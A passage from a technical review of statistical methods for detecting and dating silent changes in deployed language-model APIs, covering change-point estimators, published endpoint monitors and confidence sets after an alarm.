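runs, assuming equal noise. For p = 0.2 the error is 25 times as large. A fall from 80% to 76% becomes a fall from 80% to 79.2%, and with 200 independent questions a day, the 95 per cent margin grows from ±5.5 days to about ±137 days. Restoring the original margin would take 5,000 questions a day. In a record of 100 days the team would probably not notice the change at all, since the noise-free peak is only 0.7.

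The whole-curve methods have the same problem. If 20% of the answers come from a new distribution, the overall distribution function moves only a fifth of the way towards it, so the norm of the change also shrinks to a fifth of its full size.

The team can date the change much more precisely if it knows which requests are affected. If it can separate the affected fifth of its prompts, for example by the version of the product that handled them, it has 40 questions a day that show the full 4-point fall, with five times the noise variance. The error then grows by a factor of 1/p, or 5, instead of 1/p², and the margin is about ±27 days. If the team can send all 200 questions to the affected version, the margin returns to ±5.5 days.

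Some rollouts assign whole accounts to the new version instead of single requests. A team with one test account then sees either the full change or nothing, and with p = 0.2 it has an 80% chance of seeing nothing. Spreading the prompts over many accounts and keeping a separate series for each would show which accounts moved.

The factor of 1/p² is also too pessimistic for behaviour that was almost absent before the change. In the earlier harm-scale example, every answer scored 2 until an update made a fifth of the answers score 10. If only 20% of requests reached the updated model, 4% of all answers would score 10, or about 8 in a run of 200. The chance of seeing none in the first run after the update is less than one in 3,000, so the first run with a score of 10 would almost certainly be the one where the change began.

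### Splitting the series repeatedly

The oldest way to look for several changes is binary segmentation, which Vostrikova proposed in 1981. The analyst tests the whole series for a change, splits it at the estimated date if the test detects one, and repeats this on each part until the tests detect no more changes.

If we ignore noise and use the weighted CUSUM, the first split in the illustration falls on March 3. In the 58 runs after that date, the peak is 2.1, higher than the 1.5 for the full record, because the good scores from February no longer offset the good scores from late April. The second split falls on April 9, and the procedure then stops because the peaks in the remaining parts are all below 1.36. The procedure finds the first deterioration and the main recovery, but misses the start of the bug, the return to higher effort and both ends of the system-prompt episode.

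Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false positive. Cai and Zhou therefore give each test a share of the overall significance level proportional to the length of the stretch it examines. If the overall level is 5 per cent, a stretch containing a third of the runs is tested at 1.67 per cent. The stretches on which the procedure ought to stop don't overlap, so their shares add up to no more than 5 per cent.

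Once the number of changes is settled, each date is estimated again using only the runs between the estimates on either side of it. Each stretch should contain a single change, so the error is on the same scale as for one change, and the ordinary interval applies with positions measured within the stretch.

Their theory requires the changes to be far apart. The shortest gap must grow faster than about n^0.9, or about 500 runs out of 1,000 if we ignore constants. Their simulations also suggest that finding every change is hard. In one setting, four changes of between half and two standard deviations divided the series into equal fifths, and the noise was correlated and varied over time. With 1,000 observations, their method found all four changes and no false ones in 20% of the simulated series, the best result of the six methods compared. One popular method, PELT, reported an average of 222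 changes.

In monthly US inflation data from 1983 to 2023, the method found seven changes. Three were in April, July and December 2008, when inflation surged briefly and then fell sharply. Four of the five competing methods largely missed this episode. Nobody knows the true dates, but comparing long averages tends to hide short, reversed movements like this one.

### Scanning at several scales

Another approach compares short stretches directly, so that data elsewhere in the record can't cancel a change. Kutta, Dette and Wang (2025), in *Multiscale Change Point Detection for Functional Time Series*, sum the h runs up to a candidate date, sum the h runs after it, and take the norm of the difference. They do this for every date and many window lengths h, and divide each result by a weight that depends on h so that short and long windows can share one threshold.

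The scan starts with the shortest windows because they give the narrowest intervals and are least likely to contain two changes. When a result exceeds the threshold, the procedure moves the window to the nearby date with the largest difference, records the 2h runs the window covers as an interval containing a change, and discards every other window that overlaps that interval. It then continues with the remaining windows.

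The output is a list of intervals instead of dates with margins. In a long series, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every interval contains at least one true change, whatever the spacing and size of the changes. Guaranteeing that each change also gets its own interval requires the changes to be large or far enough apart. For normal noise, the squared size of each change times the distance to its nearest neighbour must be much larger than log N, where N is the number of runs. For changes of fixed size, the gaps therefore only have to grow faster than log N, which is about 7 for 1,000 runs, ignoring constants.

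A change that is soon reversed has to meet a similar condition to be detected. Kutta and colleagues show that their method reliably detects such an episode if the episode's length times its squared size is much larger than log N, and they cite a result that no test can do so if this product is too small. For the four days with the altered system prompt, the product is 4 × (3/2.8)², or 4.6, and log 75 is 4.3. These are too close for reliable detection, and for an episode of only four days, the only way to improve detection would be to ask more questions per day.

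Their simulations used 1,000 series of curves for each setting. The first column below gives the number of changes, and the others give the percentage of series in which each change had its own interval, with no extra intervals.

| Changes | Noise | 100 runs | 200 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | independent | 6% | 82% | 99% |
| 3 | autoregressive | 5% | 62% | 99% |
| 5 | independent | 0.4% | 62% | 99% |
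| 5 | autoregressive | 0.1% | 26% | 96% |

In at least 99.9% of the series in every row, every interval the method reported contained a true change. With 100 runs, however, it reported too few intervals. For a team with three months of daily scores, an interval is therefore good evidence that something changed within it, but the absence of an interval elsewhere is only weak evidence that nothing changed there.

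The autoregressive noise in these simulations was weakly correlated, with at most about a twelfth of a curve's deviation carrying over to the next. Surprisingly, even this little dependence lowered the success rate from 62% to 26%. Part of the drop probably comes from the estimate of the long-run covariance, which the method needs to set its threshold. The changes themselves can inflate that estimate. The simulations don't show how the method would perform if half of the noise carried over.

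The method also works on distribution functions. In one simulation, the mean of a normal distribution rose by 0.05 standard deviations, and later its spread grew by 5%. The method separated the two changes in 19% of series with 100 runs and in 98% of series with 300.

### Gradual change

Anthropic plans to gradually roll out changes that might make its models less capable, so that it can catch problems earlier. If a rollout reaches a few more users every day, an outside team will see a slope in the average score instead of a step, which makes the change harder to date.

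Suppose the score falls by 4 points in a straight line over 30 days in the middle of a long series. The CUSUM peaks where the mean crosses the overall average, halfway down the slope and about 15 days after the decline began. The peak is also rounded. At m runs from the peak, the CUSUM has fallen by only δm²/(2L), where L is the length of the decline, compared with mδ/2 for an abrupt change. With noise of 2.8 points per run, the CUSUM's fall exceeds the typical noise, σ√m, after about 12 runs, compared with about two for an abrupt change.

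To estimate when the decline started, an analyst can fit a flat line followed by a slope and find the run where they meet, called a kink. If the initial level is well known and the fit uses the runs up to the end of the decline, the estimate's standard deviation is about 2σ√L/δ. Here that is 7.7 days, which gives a 95 per cent margin of ±15 days. Unlike the error for an abrupt change, this error grows when the decline is spread over more runs, because the first days of a slow decline look almost the same as no decline.

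*Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series* (Ng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding rates for changes in how a series varies around its mean. In its model, the noise level and the carry-over from one observation to the next change smoothly except where they jump or have a kink. The location error is O_P(1) observations for a jump and O_P(√n) for a kink. The paper also gives confidence intervals for both, using simulated series for jumps and a normal approximation for kinks.

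This would let a team estimate when a model's scores became more erratic, even if the average stayed the same. But the method needs long records. Ng and colleagues chose its window lengths using series of 1,000 to 4,000 observations. For a series of 1,000, their rule of thumb gives a window of 100 observations on each side of a candidate jump.

Detecting a gradual change is easier than estimating when it happened. Heinrichs and Rodríguez (2026), in *A Functional Central Limit Theorem for Locally Stationary Time Series*, construct a CUSUM test for a series of curves. In a long series, the test detects almost any departure from a constant mean, including several changes or a slow drift. It remains valid if the long-run covariance of the noise varies over time, but it does not estimate when the mean changed.

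The analyst can also choose how the test measures the size of the CUSUM curve, which matters if a change affects few users. Suppose each run gives a curve of average scores across groups of users, and the change affects only one group. The L² norm spreads that change over the whole curve, while the supremum norm takes the largest value at any point. In one of the paper's simulations, where the change was confined to a tenth of the curve, the supremum test detected changes of moderate height that the L² test largely missed.

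Correlation between successive curves raised these tests' false-positive rates more than varying noise did. The supremum test had a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent. With 500 independent curves, its actual rate was 6.5 per cent when the noise level was constant and 6.2 per cent when it tripled over the series. When up to 30 per cent of each curve's deviation carried over to the next, the rate rose to 9.4 per cent with 500 curves and 12.2 per cent with 100.

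### When the noise changes too

The standard interval uses a single long-run variance for the whole series. If the noise varies over time, that value can be far from the variance near the change, which determines the location error. A team that used an unreliable judge in the first month and a better one afterwards would get too wide an interval for a change in the third month.

Cai and Zhou replace the overall long-run variance with an estimate of its value at the change point. In a simulation with 500 observations and smoothly varying noise, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true change point 95.0% of the time and averaged 5.1 observations in length. Intervals based on the overall long-run variance contained it 98.8% of the time but averaged 18.6 observations.

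The theory behind the shorter intervals requires the long-run variance to be continuous at the change point. Cai and Zhou tested a case where it isn't, by placing a change in the mean exactly where the size of the random shocks jumped sixfold. The shorter intervals' coverage fell to 74.6% with 500 observations and 73.4% with 1,000, so a longer series did not help. Intervals based on the overall long-run variance still covered the change point 96.2% and 98.2% of the time, but they were about five times as long.

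An update to a model can easily change both the mean and the noise. For pass rates the effect on the noise is usually small, but it could be much larger if the updated model does well on some days and badly on others. If the noise changes, the analyst can estimate the long-run variance separately on each side of the change, as Luo and colleagues do, and use the asymmetric limiting distribution that Stryhn derived. Each side needs enough runs to estimate a variance, and the episode between April 16 and April 20 had only four.

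## What have monitors of deployed models found, and can they date it?

Published monitors have flagged dozens of suspected changes in deployed language models. Outside evidence confirms at least two of them. One provider had announced its change publicly, and another confirmed a change after an alarm. None of the five systems below reports a date with a margin of error. They are built for detection, so each raises an alarm when recent outputs differ enough from earlier ones. The alarm time is a poor estimate of the change point, but a team that keeps the full record can usually improve on it.

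### One token an hour

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report the largest record in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They queried 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, and collected over 1.7 million responses. The prompt was the single letter "x", and they requested only one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply. Some providers also return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gives them.

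These log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a server's arithmetic depends slightly on which other requests it is processing. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average each token's log-probability within each of two sets of responses. Their test statistic, S, is the absolute difference between the two averages, averaged over tokens. To get a p-value, they shuffle the responses between the two sets many times and count how often S is at least as large as it was for the original sets.

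They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. Given one changed and one unchanged model, S was larger for the changed one about 91% of the time. The figure was 88% for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 67% for one that compares longer answers. The gap between 91% and 88% is within the margin of error, but hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions. The log-probability test also reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra test did so only when about one in 16 was removed.

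Shuffling assumes that the responses are exchangeable if nothing has changed. This was true in the benchmark, where the researchers drew responses at random from a large pool. Hourly responses from a real server may be correlated, for example if the provider routes requests to the same hardware all day. The p-values would then be too small.

On the live endpoints they used a different rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, and flagged a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. They calculated the mean and standard deviation from 100 values of S. Using the endpoint's own history allows for some correlation, but the threshold doesn't correspond to a known rate of false alarms. Successive values of S share nearly all their responses, so 100 of them cover only about three non-overlapping pairs of windows, too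 few to estimate a standard deviation well.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. The rule flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but the live rule would miss many changes that the benchmark version can detect, because its threshold of 1.0 requires the tokens' probabilities to change by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

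No provider confirmed any of the 37. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens almost tie as the model's first choice.

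Border inputs are sensitive because of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens. If the model's raw score for token A exceeds its score for token B by g, and only those two matter, it picks A at temperature τ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)). With an exact tie, this is one half at any temperature. Suppose a small update raises g from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A becomes 50.25%, too small a change to notice. At 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, so the model almost never picks B. For an ordinary prompt, where A leads by 1 before the update, the model picks A every time at low temperature both before and after.

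In theory, a simple test can detect a change by checking whether one sample contains a token that the other lacks. The theory assumes that responses are independent and that tied tokens are equally likely. But with only three new responses per prompt, an unchanged model that chooses evenly between two tokens gives the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. With five such prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%. In practice, the researchers therefore use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies, and average it over the prompts.

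With five prompts and three responses to each, the method distinguished changed from unchanged models about 90% of the time, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the next-best method that uses only the output text did so 61% of the time. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, the first method still distinguished the models 87% of the time.

The researchers then monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. This rule keeps a single unusual day from counting as a change, but it can't detect a change in the first or last few days of the record. Eight endpoints met the condition, which is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the two studies covered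 different endpoints, and this one selected cheap ones.

One of the eight changes has a documented cause. According to its public changelog, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on January 29, 2026. Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the second model is entirely different, and that anyone whose software used the first would have been switched silently unless they had read the announcement. Two other changes, both to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other providers, may be related to a similar redirect that Together AI announced on January 23.

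Fifteen responses a day are too few to reveal a change that affects only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure faults in 2025 that, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, two or three of the fifteen daily responses would come from faulty servers, which would not normally raise the average distance above 0.5.

### Comparing whole responses

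*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts every few hours. It converts each response into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the response's content. The embeddings from one round form a fingerprint. The monitor compares each new fingerprint with a baseline using the energy distance, summed over the prompts, and computes a p-value with a permutation test. It accumulates evidence from successive p-values, and after an alarm it makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

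In controlled tests, the researchers ran a model on their own server, took hourly fingerprints, and changed one thing at a time. When they changed the model family, the version, the software that runs the model, or the numerical precision of its weights, the next fingerprint triggered an alarm. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect.

In November 2025, the monitor detected no changes on live endpoints serving Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at Moonshot, the model's creator, but almost every fingerprint at DeepInfra triggered an alarm. In December, the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

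The DeepInfra result probably comes from ignoring variation between runs. Shuffling individual responses measures only the noise within a fingerprint. If each round of requests reaches a different mix of machines, all the responses in that round share an effect that the shuffling test counts as a real difference. With 800 responses, even a small shared effect becomes significant, so the monitor reports a long list of changes even though the provider may be using the same varied machines throughout. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such randomness can make it hard to tell a change from constant mild instability.

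A shared baseline also makes the p-values dependent, because an unusual baseline makes every later comparison look slightly suspicious. Averaging measures of evidence can still be valid under this dependence, but multiplying them generally isn't, and the paper doesn't specify which the monitor does.

### Monitoring by betting

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, measure behaviour directly by sending the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model and scoring the responses, for example for toxicity. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and a small neural network uses the earlier scores to bet on how the next pair will differ. The test reports a change if the gambler's wealth reaches 20. If the versions behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches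 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as it reaches 20, without raising the probability of a false alarm above 5%.

The test also has a tolerance, ε. It divides the gambler's gain on each pair by e^ε, so the gambler profits only if the two distributions of scores differ by more than ε. This difference is the largest gap between the average scores that the best available network can produce.

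They removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning, and saved ten altered versions of each. With zero tolerance and 2,000 responses, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Comparing a model with itself gave false positives in less than 5% of trials. In a translation audit, they set the tolerance to the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. After 100 samples, the test still detected a switch to a much better translation model in nearly every trial.

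The guarantee holds only if each new pair of scores is independent of the earlier ones, a reasonable assumption if the auditor draws fresh prompts and both versions stay fixed during the test. The test doesn't estimate when the model changed, so an auditor who repeats it every month learns only that the change came between two audits.

A deployed product usually has no old version running beside it. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the betting approach to a single stream of text or images. The method sets aside a calibration sample from before monitoring began, and the gambler's winnings depend on how much each new observation differs from that sample in the direction the gambler guessed. A language model can generate the guesses as yes/no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the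 atmosphere.

The method controls the average number of observations before a false alarm. This guarantee assumes independent observations and becomes exact only as the calibration sample grows, but a sample of 30 was enough in simulations. In one test, the share of reviews mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The version of the method that proposed questions identified the right question and raised the alarm sooner than all the monitors with a fixed measure except one that was given the shift in advance.

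They also applied it to an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. They already knew that the provider had updated the model, and used notes from the 60 days before and after the update. The adaptive monitors again raised the alarm faster than the fixed ones. After the update, doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary material, and many rheumatologists independently reported the same improvements.

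### Why the alarm comes late

An alarm needs evidence to accumulate after the change, so it always comes with a delay. The size of the delay is easiest to see with Page's sequential CUSUM from 1954. After each run it adds the logarithm of how much more probable the score is under the new distribution than under the old one. It returns to zero whenever the total becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds log A. For normal scores the total grows by δ²/(2σ²) per run on average after the change, so the delay is about

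2 log A × σ²/δ² runs.

With A = 1,000, this is about 14 times σ²/δ². Saha and Ramdas simulated a shift of one standard deviation with this threshold and found an average delay of about 13 observations, compared with the 14 predicted by the formula. For the fall from 80% to 76% at 200 questions a day, the predicted delay is 7 days, while a least-squares estimate of the shift's date from a long record has an average error of 1.5 days. For a one-point fall, the predicted delay is about 110 days and the average error of the estimate is 24 days.

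Subtracting the expected delay from the alarm time doesn't solve the problem, because the delay depends on the unknown size of the change. Suppose a change shifts the tokens' log-probabilities by D on average in the log-probability study, which uses 24-hour windows. After j hours, only j of the 24 responses in the later window come from the altered model, so S is about D × j/24, ignoring noise. S crosses 1.0 after 20 hours if D is 1.2 and after 6 hours if D is 4. In both cases it peaks 24 hours after the change, when the boundary between the windows is at the time of the change. Subtracting 24 hours from the time of the peak therefore gives a much better date than the alarm does.

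### Dating the change from the stored record

After an alarm, a team can apply a location estimator to all the runs it has stored. The monitor by Zhou and colleagues already does something similar at every step to guess which observations came before the change. One version applies the least-squares estimator to embeddings. The monitor's betting procedure requires only a provisional estimate of the change date, and the paper gives no error bound for that estimate.

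The choice of estimator matters here because a good monitor raises the alarm soon after the change. Suppose the pass rate falls from 80% to 76% after run 200 and the alarm sounds at run 207. Without noise, the plain CUSUM would reach 27 points at the true change and 14 in the middle of the record. But noise gives the CUSUM a standard deviation of about 20 points there, so its peak could easily be a hundred runs too early. Without noise, the least-squares statistic would be 3.7 standard deviations at the true change and 0.7 in the middle, so least squares is much more likely to date the change accurately.

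The stopping rule also distorts the estimated size of the fall, because it ends the record in response to low recent scores. Changing the estimator doesn't solve this. In the example, Page's rule sounds the alarm when the average fall over the m runs since its total was last zero reaches about 2 + 13.8/m points. The apparent fall therefore depends almost entirely on how long the alarm took.

| Runs from the last zero to the alarm | Apparent fall | 95% margin calculated from it |
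|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 points | ±3.0 runs |
| 7 | 4.0 points | ±5.6 runs |
| 14 | 3.0 points | ±9.9 runs |

The true fall is 4 points in every row, and the usual margin for its timing is ±5.5 runs. A team whose alarm came quickly would report an interval that is too narrow.

The average of another 20 runs collected after the alarm estimates the new level without this distortion, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The extra runs also move the change away from the end of the record, and if the alarm was false, the scores will probably return to their old level. This works only if the model doesn't change again in the meantime, and a team that has to decide immediately which results to discard can't wait 20 days.

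### Confidence sets after an alarm

Confidence sets that are exact for a record of fixed length don't remain valid after an alarm. CONCH assumes that every ordering of the runs on each side of the change is equally likely. Once we know that the alarm sounded at run 207 and not earlier, the orderings are no longer equally likely, because some of them would have set it off sooner.

Statisticians have only recently developed general methods for this situation. Ding in 2003 and Wu in 2007 constructed bounds on the change point for use after Page's CUSUM signals a change, but their methods required the distributions before and after the change to be known, and the guarantees held only in the limit. Wu estimates the change point as the last run at which the CUSUM was zero. Saha and Ramdas found that Wu's confidence sets contained the true change point less often than intended.

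Their own method works with any automatic detector. For each date t before the alarm, it measures the evidence that the change came at some other date, using likelihood ratios if the distributions before and after the change are known. It keeps t in the confidence set if this evidence is below 2/(αr_t), where α is the permitted error rate and r_t is the probability of no alarm before t if nothing has changed. For a 90 per cent set, the threshold is 20 if a false alarm before t is impossible and 40 if its probability is one half. The threshold has to rise because the guarantee covers only records in which the alarm follows the change. If such records are rare, even a few errors would be a large share of them.

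In the simulation with a shift of one standard deviation, these sets contained about 12 dates on average and included the true date about 94% of the time. A version that finds its thresholds by simulation gave smaller sets, of 9 or 10 dates, which included the true date 91% of the time. When the method was given only bounds on the means (at most 0.25 before the shift and at least 0.75 after it) instead of their exact values of 0 and 1, the sets grew to about 24 dates, and the detector's delay grew by a similar factor.

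The simulation version also allows correlated runs if the analyst knows the form of the correlation. For each candidate date, the analyst generates many artificial series with a change at that date, runs the detector on each, and checks whether the real record looks unusual among them. A team could do this with autoregressive noise, but it would have to estimate how much noise carries over, and the exact guarantee doesn't allow for errors in that estimate. The detector must also be a program that the team can rerun, which rules out judging by eye from a chart that scores have dropped.

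Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, date a change without knowing the distribution before or after it. To test date t, they move forward from t, ranking each new score among all the scores since t. If the change happened at t, all these scores come from the new distribution and their ranks are random. If it happened later, the first scores come from the old distribution and the later ones stand out. A similar test runs backwards to rule out dates that are too late. The method requires the scores on each side of the change to be exchangeable, but unlike CONCH it doesn't require the two sides to be independent.

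One test used a stream of handwritten digits that switched from 3s to 7s, with the first 7 at position 400. The 90 per cent set for the switch was positions 395 to 400. When a fifth of the digits on each side of the switch were of the wrong kind, the set was 396 to 407.

The forward test alone gives the earliest plausible date of the change, which is often what a team needs. In an experiment where a stream of wines switched from white to red at position 400, the test placed the change after position 386 with 90% confidence. The team that used a deployed model to label documents could use the same kind of bound to decide which labels to keep. A backward test gives the latest plausible date, after which all the data come from the altered model.

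The proof that these sets stay short requires the number of observations between the change and the alarm to grow with the logarithm of the change's position. An alarm raised very soon after the change can therefore leave its date uncertain. Correlation between runs is a bigger problem for evaluation data, because an autoregressive series isn't exchangeable and the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

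### Did anything that matters change?

The most sensitive monitors can detect changes that no user would notice. At one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues flagged, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means the provider altered how the software converts tokens to text. Parasail did change its service by switching hardware, but the alarm doesn't show that the answers became better or worse. The researchers argue that providers should disclose any systematic change because it can affect reproducibility. That is a good reason to monitor such changes, but not every alarm is evidence of a change in safety or quality.

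A monitor that checks only first tokens can also miss changes that users notice. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which leaves the first token unchanged.

Xie recommends monitoring a score linked to safety, validity or performance on a task. Such scores are more meaningful but noisier. A team could therefore use a sensitive signal to propose a date, and a behavioural score to test whether anything important changed then. Because the date is fixed in advance, the team only has to compare the average scores before and after it. If the pass rate fell by one point at 200 questions a day, 100 independent runs on each side of the date would give a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Estimating the date from the pass rates alone would give a 95 per cent margin of ±88 days.

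This assumes that the same event caused both changes, which is hard to establish at an endpoint that changes often. The log-probability monitor flagged three changes to one model at Nebius between August and October 2025. At about one a month, a margin of ±88 days around the date of a behavioural change would include roughly six technical changes, any of which could be the cause. If the team tests all six dates and keeps the one with the largest difference, it also has to correct for having searched. Running an instrument such as Kaplan's shortly before and after each technical alarm would narrow the candidates much more than a longer series of daily pass rates.
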